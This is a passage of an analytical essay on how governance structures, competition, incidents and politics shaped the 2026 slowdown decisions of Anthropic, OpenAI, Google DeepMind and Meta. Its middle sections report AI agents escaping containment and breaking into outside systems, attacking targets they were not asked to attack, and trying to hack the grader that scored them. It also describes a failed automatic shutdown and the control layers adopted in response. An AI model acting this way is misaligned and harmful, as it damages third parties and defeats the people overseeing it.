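The founders hold their votes through a single special share that gives them no claim on profits. New share issues can't dilute it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that if most of the founders can't agree, the share's votes follow those of the public shareholders. The share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The founders own about 240 million ordinary shares each, together roughly a tenth of the company, and each has pledged to give away 80 percent. If they all do, they will own about 2 percent of Anthropic and still win any general vote they agree on.

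The trust is supposed to be independent of founders and investors. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors, although the founders helped to choose the first ones. One of the five seats was vacant at the time of the listing. The other four trustees are Neil Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Such trustees might well stop a reckless or dishonest chief executive, but it is less clear that they would overrule a respected one who wanted to release a model that some safety researchers thought too dangerous.

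The board may also not get to decide on such a release. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar quoted by Stokel-Walker, could not recall seeing any explicit requirement in the prospectus that management leave the decision to the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that, before the listing, the trust did have a right to advance notice of certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

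The trust's majority also depends on filling its seats. In early October, as loops pointed out, one of its four board seats had been empty since May. Of the six remaining directors, the trust had elected three and shareholders had elected three. If they had split evenly over a risky release, Amodei, the chief executive, could have broken the tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

With all four seats filled, directors elected by the trust could dismiss Amodei even if every founder objected. But Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If he is right, Amodei could survive a dismissal much as Altman did, except that Anthropic's employees would use a formal vote instead of a threat to resign.

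Investors used to have more of this power. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* warned that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust, on terms that Anthropic had not published. As recently as June 2026, Fortune described a "kill switch" that a large enough majority of investors could use. The new structure appears to have moved the final say from investors to people who work at Anthropic. With its S-1, Anthropic also published the trust agreement, which critics had long asked for, so the listing made its governance easier to check.

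### What investors can still do

Anthropic warns buyers of its ordinary shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. Amazon and Google, which owned 14.6 and 13.4 percent of the company after the listing, have even less say in general votes. Investors therefore can't pressure Amodei by threatening to vote him out, which is how shareholders usually discipline a chief executive.

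Suppliers can put pressure on a company's leader through contracts. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes an agreement that lets Google tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Anthropic blacked out the targets in the public version, so outsiders can't work out how long Anthropic could hold back a model before losing the money. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that $10 billion of Google's conditional financing remained after the listing, but cautions that there is no evidence that a supplier has used such rights to influence Anthropic.

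Bills for computing power may limit Amodei more than any single investor does. About $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due in the year from 30 September 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. If a pause stopped revenue from growing, Anthropic would therefore fall short even before paying its staff. But the listing has made a pause of a few months easier to afford. Anthropic kept about $117 billion from the share sales, on top of the cash it already had, so it could cover the gap for a year or more.

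A pause of several years would be harder to afford, since Anthropic's commitments total roughly $900 billion and it can pay them only if its revenue keeps growing fast. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, put its future leases for computing and infrastructure at $417 billion. Anthropic's leaders made these commitments themselves, which limits what they can do if they later come to believe that the whole industry should stop.

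The share price also puts pressure on leaders, even those whom nobody can vote out. When the price falls, employees' shares are worth less, and a company that needs more capital raises less from each share it sells. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value Anthropic at a discount because of its duty to the public, especially when a dispute like the one with the Pentagon reminded them of it. So far, caution has not always lowered Anthropic's share price, which rose after Amodei announced his delays in November.

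Founder control protects founders whatever they believe. It would protect Amodei whether he gave up a year of sales to test a model or decided that the risks were exaggerated. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) makes a similar point about the small group whose judgement will shape Claude for years. The special share is also poor evidence that Anthropic's founders care about safety, because many founders want to keep control. Of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of shares, according to Lichtenberg, while trusts like Anthropic's are much rarer.

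### A new head at Google DeepMind

Google announced on 5 August 2026 that Koray Kavukcuoglu would take over DeepMind from Demis Hassabis. Hassabis became DeepMind's chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. According to Nolan, he had already begun to move from daily management towards long-term strategy and scientific uses of AI, and the announcement made that formal. Kavukcuoglu now oversees the Gemini models, frontier research and the Gemini app, according to Hürriyet Daily News, but he did not get the title of chief executive.

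The reported reasons were mainly commercial. Google's next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, had missed its June launch date. Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, had gone to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper had gone to Anthropic. Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026) reports that Pichai said the changes would speed up Google's work on AI. None of this suggests a dispute over safety. But if Google wanted models sooner and therefore replaced a leader who had signed the extinction statement, competition would have helped decide whose beliefs guided the laboratory. That would fit the structural account even if the laboratory's conduct later changed with its leader.

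Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left at the same time to start a company that aims to automate research. He told The New York Times that working outside a public company would let his team make decisions that weren't purely in its financial interest. Dean was describing Alphabet, one of the richest companies in the world, so wealth evidently doesn't remove this financial pressure.

It is too early to attribute any change in DeepMind's safety conduct to Kavukcuoglu. The latest AI Safety Index stopped collecting evidence two months before he took over, so its grades describe the laboratory under Hassabis. Work on the models released in the months after he took over had mostly begun under Hassabis. In September, Google and its main rivals signed the White House accord on safety audits, which could change how DeepMind tests its models regardless of who runs it. A fairer test would compare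 DeepMind with OpenAI and Anthropic over the next year or two and look for changes the other two do not share, such as delayed safety reports or a weaker safety framework. Kavukcuoglu had worked at DeepMind for 13 years before taking over, so he may share many of Hassabis's views.

### Whose beliefs would survive a conflict with profit?

Amodei is in the strongest position of the three leaders, at least to carry out a pause of some months. Investors can't remove him, his company has plenty of cash, and the people who can protect him are his co-founders and staff, many of whom joined because they shared his worries. He would be much less secure if he lost their support, since four of the seven founders can control the special share without him and the trust's directors could then dismiss him.

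Altman looks secure after defeating the board in 2023, but his position would be harder to predict if he wanted to put safety first at great cost. Employees and investors defended him when his removal threatened the value of their shares, and they might not do so if his own decisions threatened it. The foundation could support him, and the Safety and Security Committee could halt a release that he also wanted to stop, but neither could replace the money if investors refused to provide more.

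At DeepMind, Kavukcuoglu has the least managerial discretion of the three. He reports to Pichai, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of Alphabet's votes, so Pichai, Page or Brin could in effect overrule him. Google could afford a long delay more easily than OpenAI could, but Kavukcuoglu can't decide on one against their wishes. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's founders had spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure, partly because they thought no single company should control such powerful technology, and that Google had turned them down.

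## Leaders' calls to slow down and what followed

In early 2026, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis both said they would prefer AI to advance more slowly. But both suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators, Semafor reported. At the time, Hassabis still ran Google DeepMind, and Anthropic was about to drop its general commitment to pause.

A leader who feared catastrophe could sincerely hold this position. In the discussion of StanislavKrym's post, the commenter RogerDearnaley put Amodei's estimates of the chance of catastrophe at 15 to 25 percent. Someone who thought the risk was that high could still think it dangerous to stop alone and leave AI development to less careful rivals. But a leader who never meant to slow down could say the same thing, because it commits them to nothing until rivals agree. Such statements become more informative once rivals agree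 or a leader slows down without waiting for them, and both happened in autumn 2026.

### What changed over the summer

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the attack involved compromised accounts on four services and led to a Senate investigation. Amodei wrote that the agents had acted as a "fanatically devoted collective". They attacked targets unrelated to their task without being asked to, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work.

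The attack did little damage, but Amodei worried about what a more capable swarm with the same faults could do. He thought that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Other companies had similar incidents. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered outside systems without permission, and that Meta disclosed a testing incident of its own. An OpenAI agent had also got past restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics website in June, which the Australian authorities did not learn until September. The New York Times later reported that people inside OpenAI had raised safety concerns months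 before the first break-ins and that executives had dismissed the concerns, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). If so, OpenAI's leaders had heard about the danger before the summer, and the main change since then was that it had become public.

Amodei also thought that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer because it was helping to build its successors. METR's later estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before supports this. He said he had not wanted the pause that others proposed in 2023 because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent. Using them to study alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Researchers could learn far more from the models of 2026, which made extra time more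 useful.

This explanation helps the belief account because it shows how a leader could act differently while remaining just as afraid. It fits 2023 better than early 2026, when Amodei already wanted a slower pace and cited competition as the obstacle.

Employees had called for a slowdown before their leaders did. Constantin counted 1,134 signatures from staff at OpenAI and other AI companies in July. The signatories of the staff letter wanted governments to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. Some of Anthropic's senior leaders and many of its employees signed, according to a company post quoted by Fortune (2026). Chief executives who worried about losing researchers therefore had a reason to support slower development, whatever they thought of the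 danger.

### Amodei's three steps

By 11 September, Altman had discussed a voluntary safety pause with OpenAI's staff, one that he would try to coordinate with rival companies, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* the next day. By pacing he did not mean halting training or technical progress. He meant that companies should take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outsiders should confirm they had done so. He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

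- Embedded evaluators: every frontier company gives a team of outsiders continuing, employee-like access. The team checks whether the company follows its own safety commitments, reports incidents, and helps assess how the company trains its models as well as the finished models.
- Democratic coordination: companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
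- Global coordination: democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators immediately, whatever its rivals did. Evaluators can give rivals evidence that a company has slowed down, though they don't slow it down themselves. In models where firms can secretly build a lead, joint restraint is hard to sustain without such evidence. Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators' supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. The comparison makes the arrangement sound stronger than it is, because bank supervisors have legal powers and Anthropic's evaluators are there at its invitation.

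A joint slowdown by AI companies could look like a violation of American antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would need government support. TechSpot reported later that month that Altman's backing for the plan had already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. Leaders who say they can't slow down together without the government are therefore describing a real obstacle, even if it also gives them a convenient reason not to slow down.

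Competition with China also limits any slowdown. Amodei wrote that the democracies could slow down only by as much as American companies led Chinese ones, because otherwise projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. In November he estimated that this lead was rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Yet in September he had written that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. By his figures, the democracies could safely gain a year at most, the low end of what he wanted. Gaining more time would require an agreement with China or a longer lead, and Amodei has called for both cooperation with China and continued limits on its access to chips. The White House has since taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei welcomed the move.

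### Nine hours of agreement

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that three of Amodei's rivals endorsed his essay on the day he published it. The essay appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern time. About an hour later Musk wrote "Dario is right", and at 12:30 p.m. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work.

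Two of these endorsements involved little commitment. Hassabis no longer ran Google DeepMind, and Musk had started xAI in 2023, the same year he signed a letter calling for a six-month pause.

Leaders with such different records are unlikely to have changed their minds independently within nine hours. One explanation is political pressure. The midterm elections were 51 days away, members of Congress were begging the Speaker to keep the House in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban the most advanced systems. Berkowitz thought that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Another possible explanation is that several leaders were each willing to slow down only if the others did too. In that case, none of them would have had much reason to speak until one made a public offer, which the rest could then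 accept quickly.

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, proposed a test of whether the calls to slow down were sincere. He challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, this was "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop". A company that slowed down alone, at a real loss to itself, would partly answer him. But waiting for a law wouldn't prove him right, because a rule for everyone can reduce the danger far more than one company's restraint, as Gan's model suggests.

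### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI had already slowed down before Sacks issued his challenge. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its Astra model might be critically dangerous in cyberattacks. The company also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

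The second pause followed another failure, on 20 September, when a research model gained limited internet access from a restricted training environment. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed. The run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI then suspended the training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their use with tools, until 1 October. It also abandoned that model's training run and planned a new one.

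Altman and Greg Brockman later wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". That is probably true, since abandoning a training run wastes computing power and time. But a pause could also free chips to serve customers, and OpenAI was so short of computing power that month that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. OpenAI's shutdown system had also just failed, which gave the company good reason to stop regardless of what Altman believed about extinction.

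Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune in early September that the companies' temporary slowdowns were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions, and said companies still seemed to lack serious controls to prevent incidents.

OpenAI has since done some of what he asked. It said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, that developers should have to document a frontier model's safety before continuing its reinforcement learning. Ideally they would write a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument of the kind used in other safety-critical industries, but OpenAI treated this as a goal it was still working towards. By mid-November it was running frontier training without live internet access and could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order, according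 to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. These changes closely address the summer's failures and should outlast the pauses that led to them.

### What Google, Meta and xAI signed

Google, Meta and xAI joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Mark Zuckerberg signed for Meta, Musk for xAI and Sundar Pichai for Google. Pichai's signature matters more than Hassabis's post because Pichai has authority over the laboratory.

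Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

| Layer | Task |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment in training and in use, and keep them from hacking outside systems |
| An internal team | Check that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they find |
| An external auditor or evaluator | Assess the controls independently |
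| An independent committee of the board | Receive reports from all of the above and make sure the company acts on them |

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal requirements. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

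All of them agreed to the same text, so the accord can't show which company's leaders care most about safety. But it shows that a president can get leaders with very different beliefs to make the same promise on the same day, as the structural account would predict. Two weeks earlier, Musk, Altman and Hassabis had agreed that AI should advance more slowly, but the accord sets no limit on speed.

Under the accord's third layer, an auditor could assess a company's controls once a year and leave. Anthropic's arrangement goes further in this respect, because its embedded evaluators are supposed to have continuing access. Amodei said in November that they had begun work.

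### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic had decided that the next generation required better alignment and security than the company had at the time. He said no incident or credible concern about one had prompted the decision. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

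Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", and a delay of that length would use up about half of a three-month lead. But investors did not treat the delay as a serious loss. Anthropic's shares kept rising after the market opened and finished the day 15.9 percent higher.

Lotz reported that Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps to build a better one. Amodei wants a law to impose a similar but longer wait on every frontier company, starting at perhaps 60 to 90 days.

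Amodei still considered stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, in his view, a leading company can pull its rivals towards better practices. Mowshowitz objected that Amodei also admits a company that is behind can do this, though less powerfully. If so, Anthropic would lose only part of its influence by falling to second place, and it would stop encouraging its rivals to race towards superintelligence.

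### OpenAI's proposed limits

A few hours later, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but a company would have to show it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI presented the limits as a way to keep people in control of the future. It argued that companies had to follow the same rules because otherwise the cautious ones would fall behind. In early 2026, Amodei and Hassabis had attached much the same condition to slowing down.

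As a common measure OpenAI suggested perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

A model that gives each correct word a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, and raising that probability to 1/2 lowers the perplexity to 2, so a lower score is better. OpenAI called perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ", and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's scores the week before. The scores are hard to dispute if everyone uses the same text. But reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text, so a company might stay within a perplexity limit while its models became more dangerous.

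The proposal also lacks most of what would make it binding. Its first threshold is meant to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but it includes no number. As Constantin noted, it doesn't specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. It is a more specific version of the conditional position, and it commits OpenAI to little until others accept it.

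### How much time the steps buy

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, thinks Anthropic's steps are far too small. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated how much each step would delay AI that fully automates AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Step | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
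|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait after every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait after every new model | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

In his model, Anthropic's training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, though he thought this estimate slightly too low. A delay of at least 42 days could achieve less than a 14-day waiting period mainly because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the training run can use whatever the researchers have learned by the time it starts. The waiting period would apply repeatedly, and it slows the research itself.

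Even a waiting period costs less time than its length suggests, because researchers can go on using the previous model. The loss is roughly

waiting period × (1 − old research speed / new research speed).

If the old model makes research twice as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one makes it three times as fast, a 14-day wait delays research by 14 × (1 − 2/3) days, or just under 5. If the new model made research ten times as fast, the same wait would delay it by about 11 days. A waiting period therefore slows a company most when its models are improving one another fastest, which is when Amodei thinks a speed limit matters most.

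Lifland's estimates are medians of very wide ranges, and he assumes that a company applies the wait to every improvement. He welcomed the 14-day experiment, partly because it would give a company practice at pacing. His larger disagreement with Amodei is about how much time the world needs. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland thinks that would take many years of slower development, far more than the American lead allows, and so probably requires an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States was serious, and resume slowly only if negotiations failed.

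### Launches in the same weeks

The companies kept releasing products while their leaders called for restraint.

| Step towards caution in 2026 | Launch at about the same time |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning pause, announced on 18 August | OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September |
| Anthropic's announcement in early September that it had paused some training | Anthropic released models whose safeguards interrupted users less often |
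| OpenAI's pause from 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI presented a personal assistant and other products for more independent AI on 29 September |
| Anthropic's delay of its next training run from November | Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November |

These launches don't prove that the calls for restraint were insincere. Amodei had said that pacing would not mean a halt, and most of the products used models the companies had already trained. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had also paused general releases of new advanced models by the end of November. A training delay in November should affect what a company can sell in 2027, so its commercial cost will not be visible until then.

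OpenAI's other plans suggest that it expected to keep growing quickly. Altman had said the company would delay its share listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". By the end of September it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. OpenAI could spend that money on safety, but investors who pay that price expect much larger revenues.

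### Conviction, capture or politics?

Sacks's suspicion of regulatory capture has some basis. Amodei wants a law that would require all frontier companies to admit embedded evaluators, as Anthropic already does, and he supports export controls that would hold back its Chinese competitors. But other parts of his November proposals would be odd for a company seeking regulatory capture. He wrote that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that complying with AI laws should not protect a company from lawsuits. He also wanted the government to be able to block models that posed an unacceptable risk, including those a company only trained or used internally. These are only proposals, and what Anthropic's lobbyists accept in the next Congress will be better evidence.

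Incidents and elections explain the timing better than capture does. Both of OpenAI's pauses came right after its own failures, and the leaders' endorsements and the accord came in the weeks before an election in which AI had become an issue. Anthropic's training delay came after the election, but politics may have played a part there too. Heather A. Cam, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, pointed out that the six-week delay would end around when the new Congress took office, and worried that it was a feint.

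Anthropic delayed its next model even though no law, accord or incident required it to and its competitors had made no binding promise to wait. Structural pressures alone could still explain the delay, including the new Congress, the company's interest in protecting its model from thieves, and investors' reaction. They would less easily explain why Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators. It made that promise before the White House asked anyone for outside audits, and while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Outsiders with that much access could easily find something embarrassing, and no competitor had forced Anthropic to take that risk.

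Beliefs alone do not easily explain why leaders who had feared catastrophe for years slowed down only after agents had broken into other companies' systems. Amodei's view that a pause would have been useless in 2023 is part of the explanation. But OpenAI suspended work on its most capable models two months before Anthropic announced its training delay, although Altman is not usually considered the more worried of the two. The best predictor of whether a company stopped in September was whether its own model had just escaped.

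The account must also explain why Anthropic chose to wait 14 days when its chief executive thinks 60 to 90 would be right. The natural explanation is that he would accept the longer wait only if his rivals had to accept it too. If so, his beliefs explain why Anthropic waits at all, but competition explains most of why it doesn't wait the full 60 to 90 days.

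## Meta's change of course on open weights

Mark Zuckerberg did not join the leaders who endorsed Amodei's call for slower development on 12 September 2026. Three days later, Zuckerberg (2026) wrote that every lab already had the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, and could act without waiting for the others. He has long doubted warnings of AI catastrophe, and in 2017 he called it "pretty irresponsible" to spread doomsday scenarios. He controls about 60 percent of Meta's votes, so if leaders' beliefs matter, his should show in what the company does.

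Meta's most unusual choice was to release its leading models' weights, the trained parameters that determine how a model behaves. People who download the weights can run a model privately and train away its safeguards. With Zuckerberg in charge throughout, Meta released the weights of its Llama models from 2023 to 2025, withheld those of its new flagship in April 2026, and has released some models' weights and withheld others since August.

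### Conviction and commerce

On 23 July 2024 Zuckerberg published a letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, alongside Llama 3.1, then Meta's largest model. He argued that open models would be safer than closed ones because more people could examine them, and that wide access would stop a few companies from gathering too much power. If someone used a model to cause harm, he argued, governments and large institutions could use similar models and far more computing power to stop them. He also thought closing American models wouldn't keep them from China, whose spies could probably steal them.

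Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, made a fuller case against fears that AI could cause human extinction. He argued that intelligence does not create a wish to dominate. Humans have that wish because they evolved as a social species, and a machine would have it only if someone built it in. He also argued that language models plan badly and don't understand the physical world, so superintelligence will arrive gradually and by other methods. He expected engineers to make it safe as they build it, as they did with jet engines.

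Critics of the first argument reply that a system could seek power without an evolved drive to do so, because resources and staying switched on help with almost any goal. The break-ins of summer 2026 partly support this reply, since OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. The comparison with jet engines is also weaker for open weights, because an airline can ground a faulty engine but Meta can't recall a model from other people's computers. LeCun has not changed his mind. *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (Faisal, 2026) reports that LeCun accused Amodei in November of exaggerating the dangers so that governments would ban open models. Anthropic says it never sought a ban.

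The commercial explanation starts with Meta's advertising business, which brought in nearly all of its roughly $164 billion in revenue in 2024. Losing $1 billion in fees by giving Llama away would have cost Meta 0.6 percent of that revenue. The same loss would have cost OpenAI more than a quarter of its revenue, which was about $3.7 billion that year. A good free model also limits what rivals can charge for theirs.

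Zuckerberg himself gave commercial reasons in the 2024 letter. He wrote that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so releasing Llama didn't undercut its revenue. He complained that Apple's rules had restricted Meta's apps, and he did not want to depend on another company's closed AI in the same way. He expected outside developers to improve Llama and the tools around it. Because competition was so close, he thought releasing any one model would not give away a massive advantage. Meta's licence also protected its interests by requiring companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get its permission to use Llama, a rule that affected few companies except its largest rivals.

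Zuckerberg's beliefs and Meta's competitive interests both favored open weights in 2024, so Meta's releases that year are weak evidence for either explanation. That April, Zuckerberg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he might stop releasing weights if a qualitative change in what a model could do made releasing it irresponsible, or if the model itself became the product, which would make the economics trickier. Two years later, Meta could plausibly claim that both had happened.

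### From Llama to Muse

Llama 4 disappointed many developers when it came out in April 2025. In June, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new group called Meta Superintelligence Labs. On 30 July, Zuckerberg wrote in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. In *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*, Nolan (2025) took this as a sign that the company might release less.

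On a call with investors the same day, Zuckerberg mentioned safety again but added a commercial reason. He said some models had become so large that few outsiders could use them, so releasing them might mainly help competitors. He also said Meta's thinking had not changed much, because it had never released everything.

LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta to start a company building systems that learn how the physical world works. He considered this more promising than the language models Wang's group was making. His departure looks more like a result of Meta's new direction than a cause of it, because he left months after Zuckerberg's warning about openness and had not been running the Llama project.

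| Date | What Meta did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July 2024 | Released Llama 3.1 with open weights | Openness is good for developers, Meta and the world |
| 30 July 2025 | Said it would be careful about what it opened | New safety concerns and, on the investor call, the risk of helping competitors |
| 8 April 2026 | Launched Muse Spark with closed weights | None in the announcement, though it hoped to open later versions |
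| 10 August 2026 | Released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a small model | Spreading power widely and competing with Chinese models |
| 15 October 2026 | Released the weights of Muse Spark Open, but not those of its stronger Muse Wonder | It wants "everyone to have access to the best models" |

At first Meta offered Muse Spark only in its own apps and to selected partners, which Fortune (2026) described as even more proprietary than rivals' paid models. Meta later released Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open under different terms. Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters and a standard licence that lets anyone use it commercially (Davison, *Meta launches open AI model*, 2026). Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, and its licence includes "limited commercial terms" (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026), which let many developers use it free.

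### Danger or advantage?

If Meta withheld Muse Spark's weights because it thought the model was dangerous, it should have been at least as reluctant to release a more capable version. Meta reported in *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) that the model fell within safe margins in every category of severe risk the company had measured, and admitted that it was weak at coding and long agentic tasks. Six months later, Meta released the weights of a version that it said excelled at both, which are also the skills an AI agent needs to break into computer systems.

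Meta can answer that its April judgement applied to a model running on its own servers, with filters that anyone who downloads the weights can leave out. It gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training for this reason, and said the model met the thresholds in its framework. Perhaps Meta needed those six months to make an open version safe enough. But extra training is only a partial answer, because anyone with the weights can retrain the model.

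Competition explains the order of the releases more simply. Zuckerberg wrote in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* in August 2026 that "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable". In 2024 he had thought Meta would lose little by giving a model away because rivals were so close. A company that values a short lead will keep its newest model closed and open an older one, as Meta did. It promised on 10 August to open a version of Muse Spark 1.2 and released it on 15 October. By then it had launched version 1.3, and Constantin (2026) noted in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that Meta would not say whether it would open that one.

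Free weights would also compete with Meta's growing efforts to turn its models into products. Meta now offers developers access to its models through its own service, and Zuckerberg plans to auction extra computing power to people who want more than the free version provides.

Meanwhile, Chinese developers were giving away strong models, which gave Meta a reason to release open models too. Reuters reported in *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) that Zuckerberg asked for lower American barriers to open models so that they could compete with Chinese ones. Competition with OpenAI and Anthropic still favours keeping the best model closed, so releasing the second-best model is a reasonable response to both pressures.

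European law may have encouraged the same split. Constantin (2026), in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*, argues that the European Union's AI Act rewards it by exempting open models from some duties unless they are powerful enough to pose a systemic risk. This incentive is clearest for Muse Glimmer but doubtful for Muse Spark Open, since the exemption is meant for licences without commercial restrictions.

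Advertising revenue can't be the whole commercial explanation for Llama. Google also earns most of its revenue from advertising, yet it kept its Gemini models closed and opened only smaller ones. One difference is that Google sells access to models through its cloud business, and Meta had no such business to protect. Zuckerberg's resentment of Apple's control over his apps may also have mattered. That counts as a belief, though not one about catastrophe. By October 2026 Meta was doing roughly what Google had done since 2024, and in August 2025 OpenAI had also released open models weaker than its best. The structural account predicts this sort of convergence.

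### Did Zuckerberg's beliefs change?

The same leader reversed a policy, which counts against the belief account unless his beliefs also changed, and they did somewhat. In the August essay he called human control over AI the "ultimate question" and accepted that losing it could, at worst, put humanity in peril. He was particularly worried about AI that improves itself, and imagined such a system getting 100 times as much intelligence out of the same electricity. A laboratory with 2 percent of the world's computing power would then have the equivalent of 200 units, against 98 for everyone else combined.

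But his remedy was much the same as in 2024. He wanted many people and companies to have powerful AI so that no single system could dominate, and wrote that the most dangerous course would be for leading labs to keep powerful models for themselves. This is a reason to release more. Meta can say that letting people use a closed model through an app also spreads its benefits, but users can't inspect or modify the model, and Meta can withdraw it at any time.

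Zuckerberg also did not become cautious in the way Amodei is. He wrote that companies should keep reducing the risk of biological weapons, but that society should adjust its strategy "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge". Waiting for evidence can work for a closed model, which the company can change after release, but for open weights it could be too late. Chan and Ortutay (2026) pointed out in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that he published the essay days after a Meta model had hacked another company. He still warned in it that delaying American releases by even a month could be dangerous.

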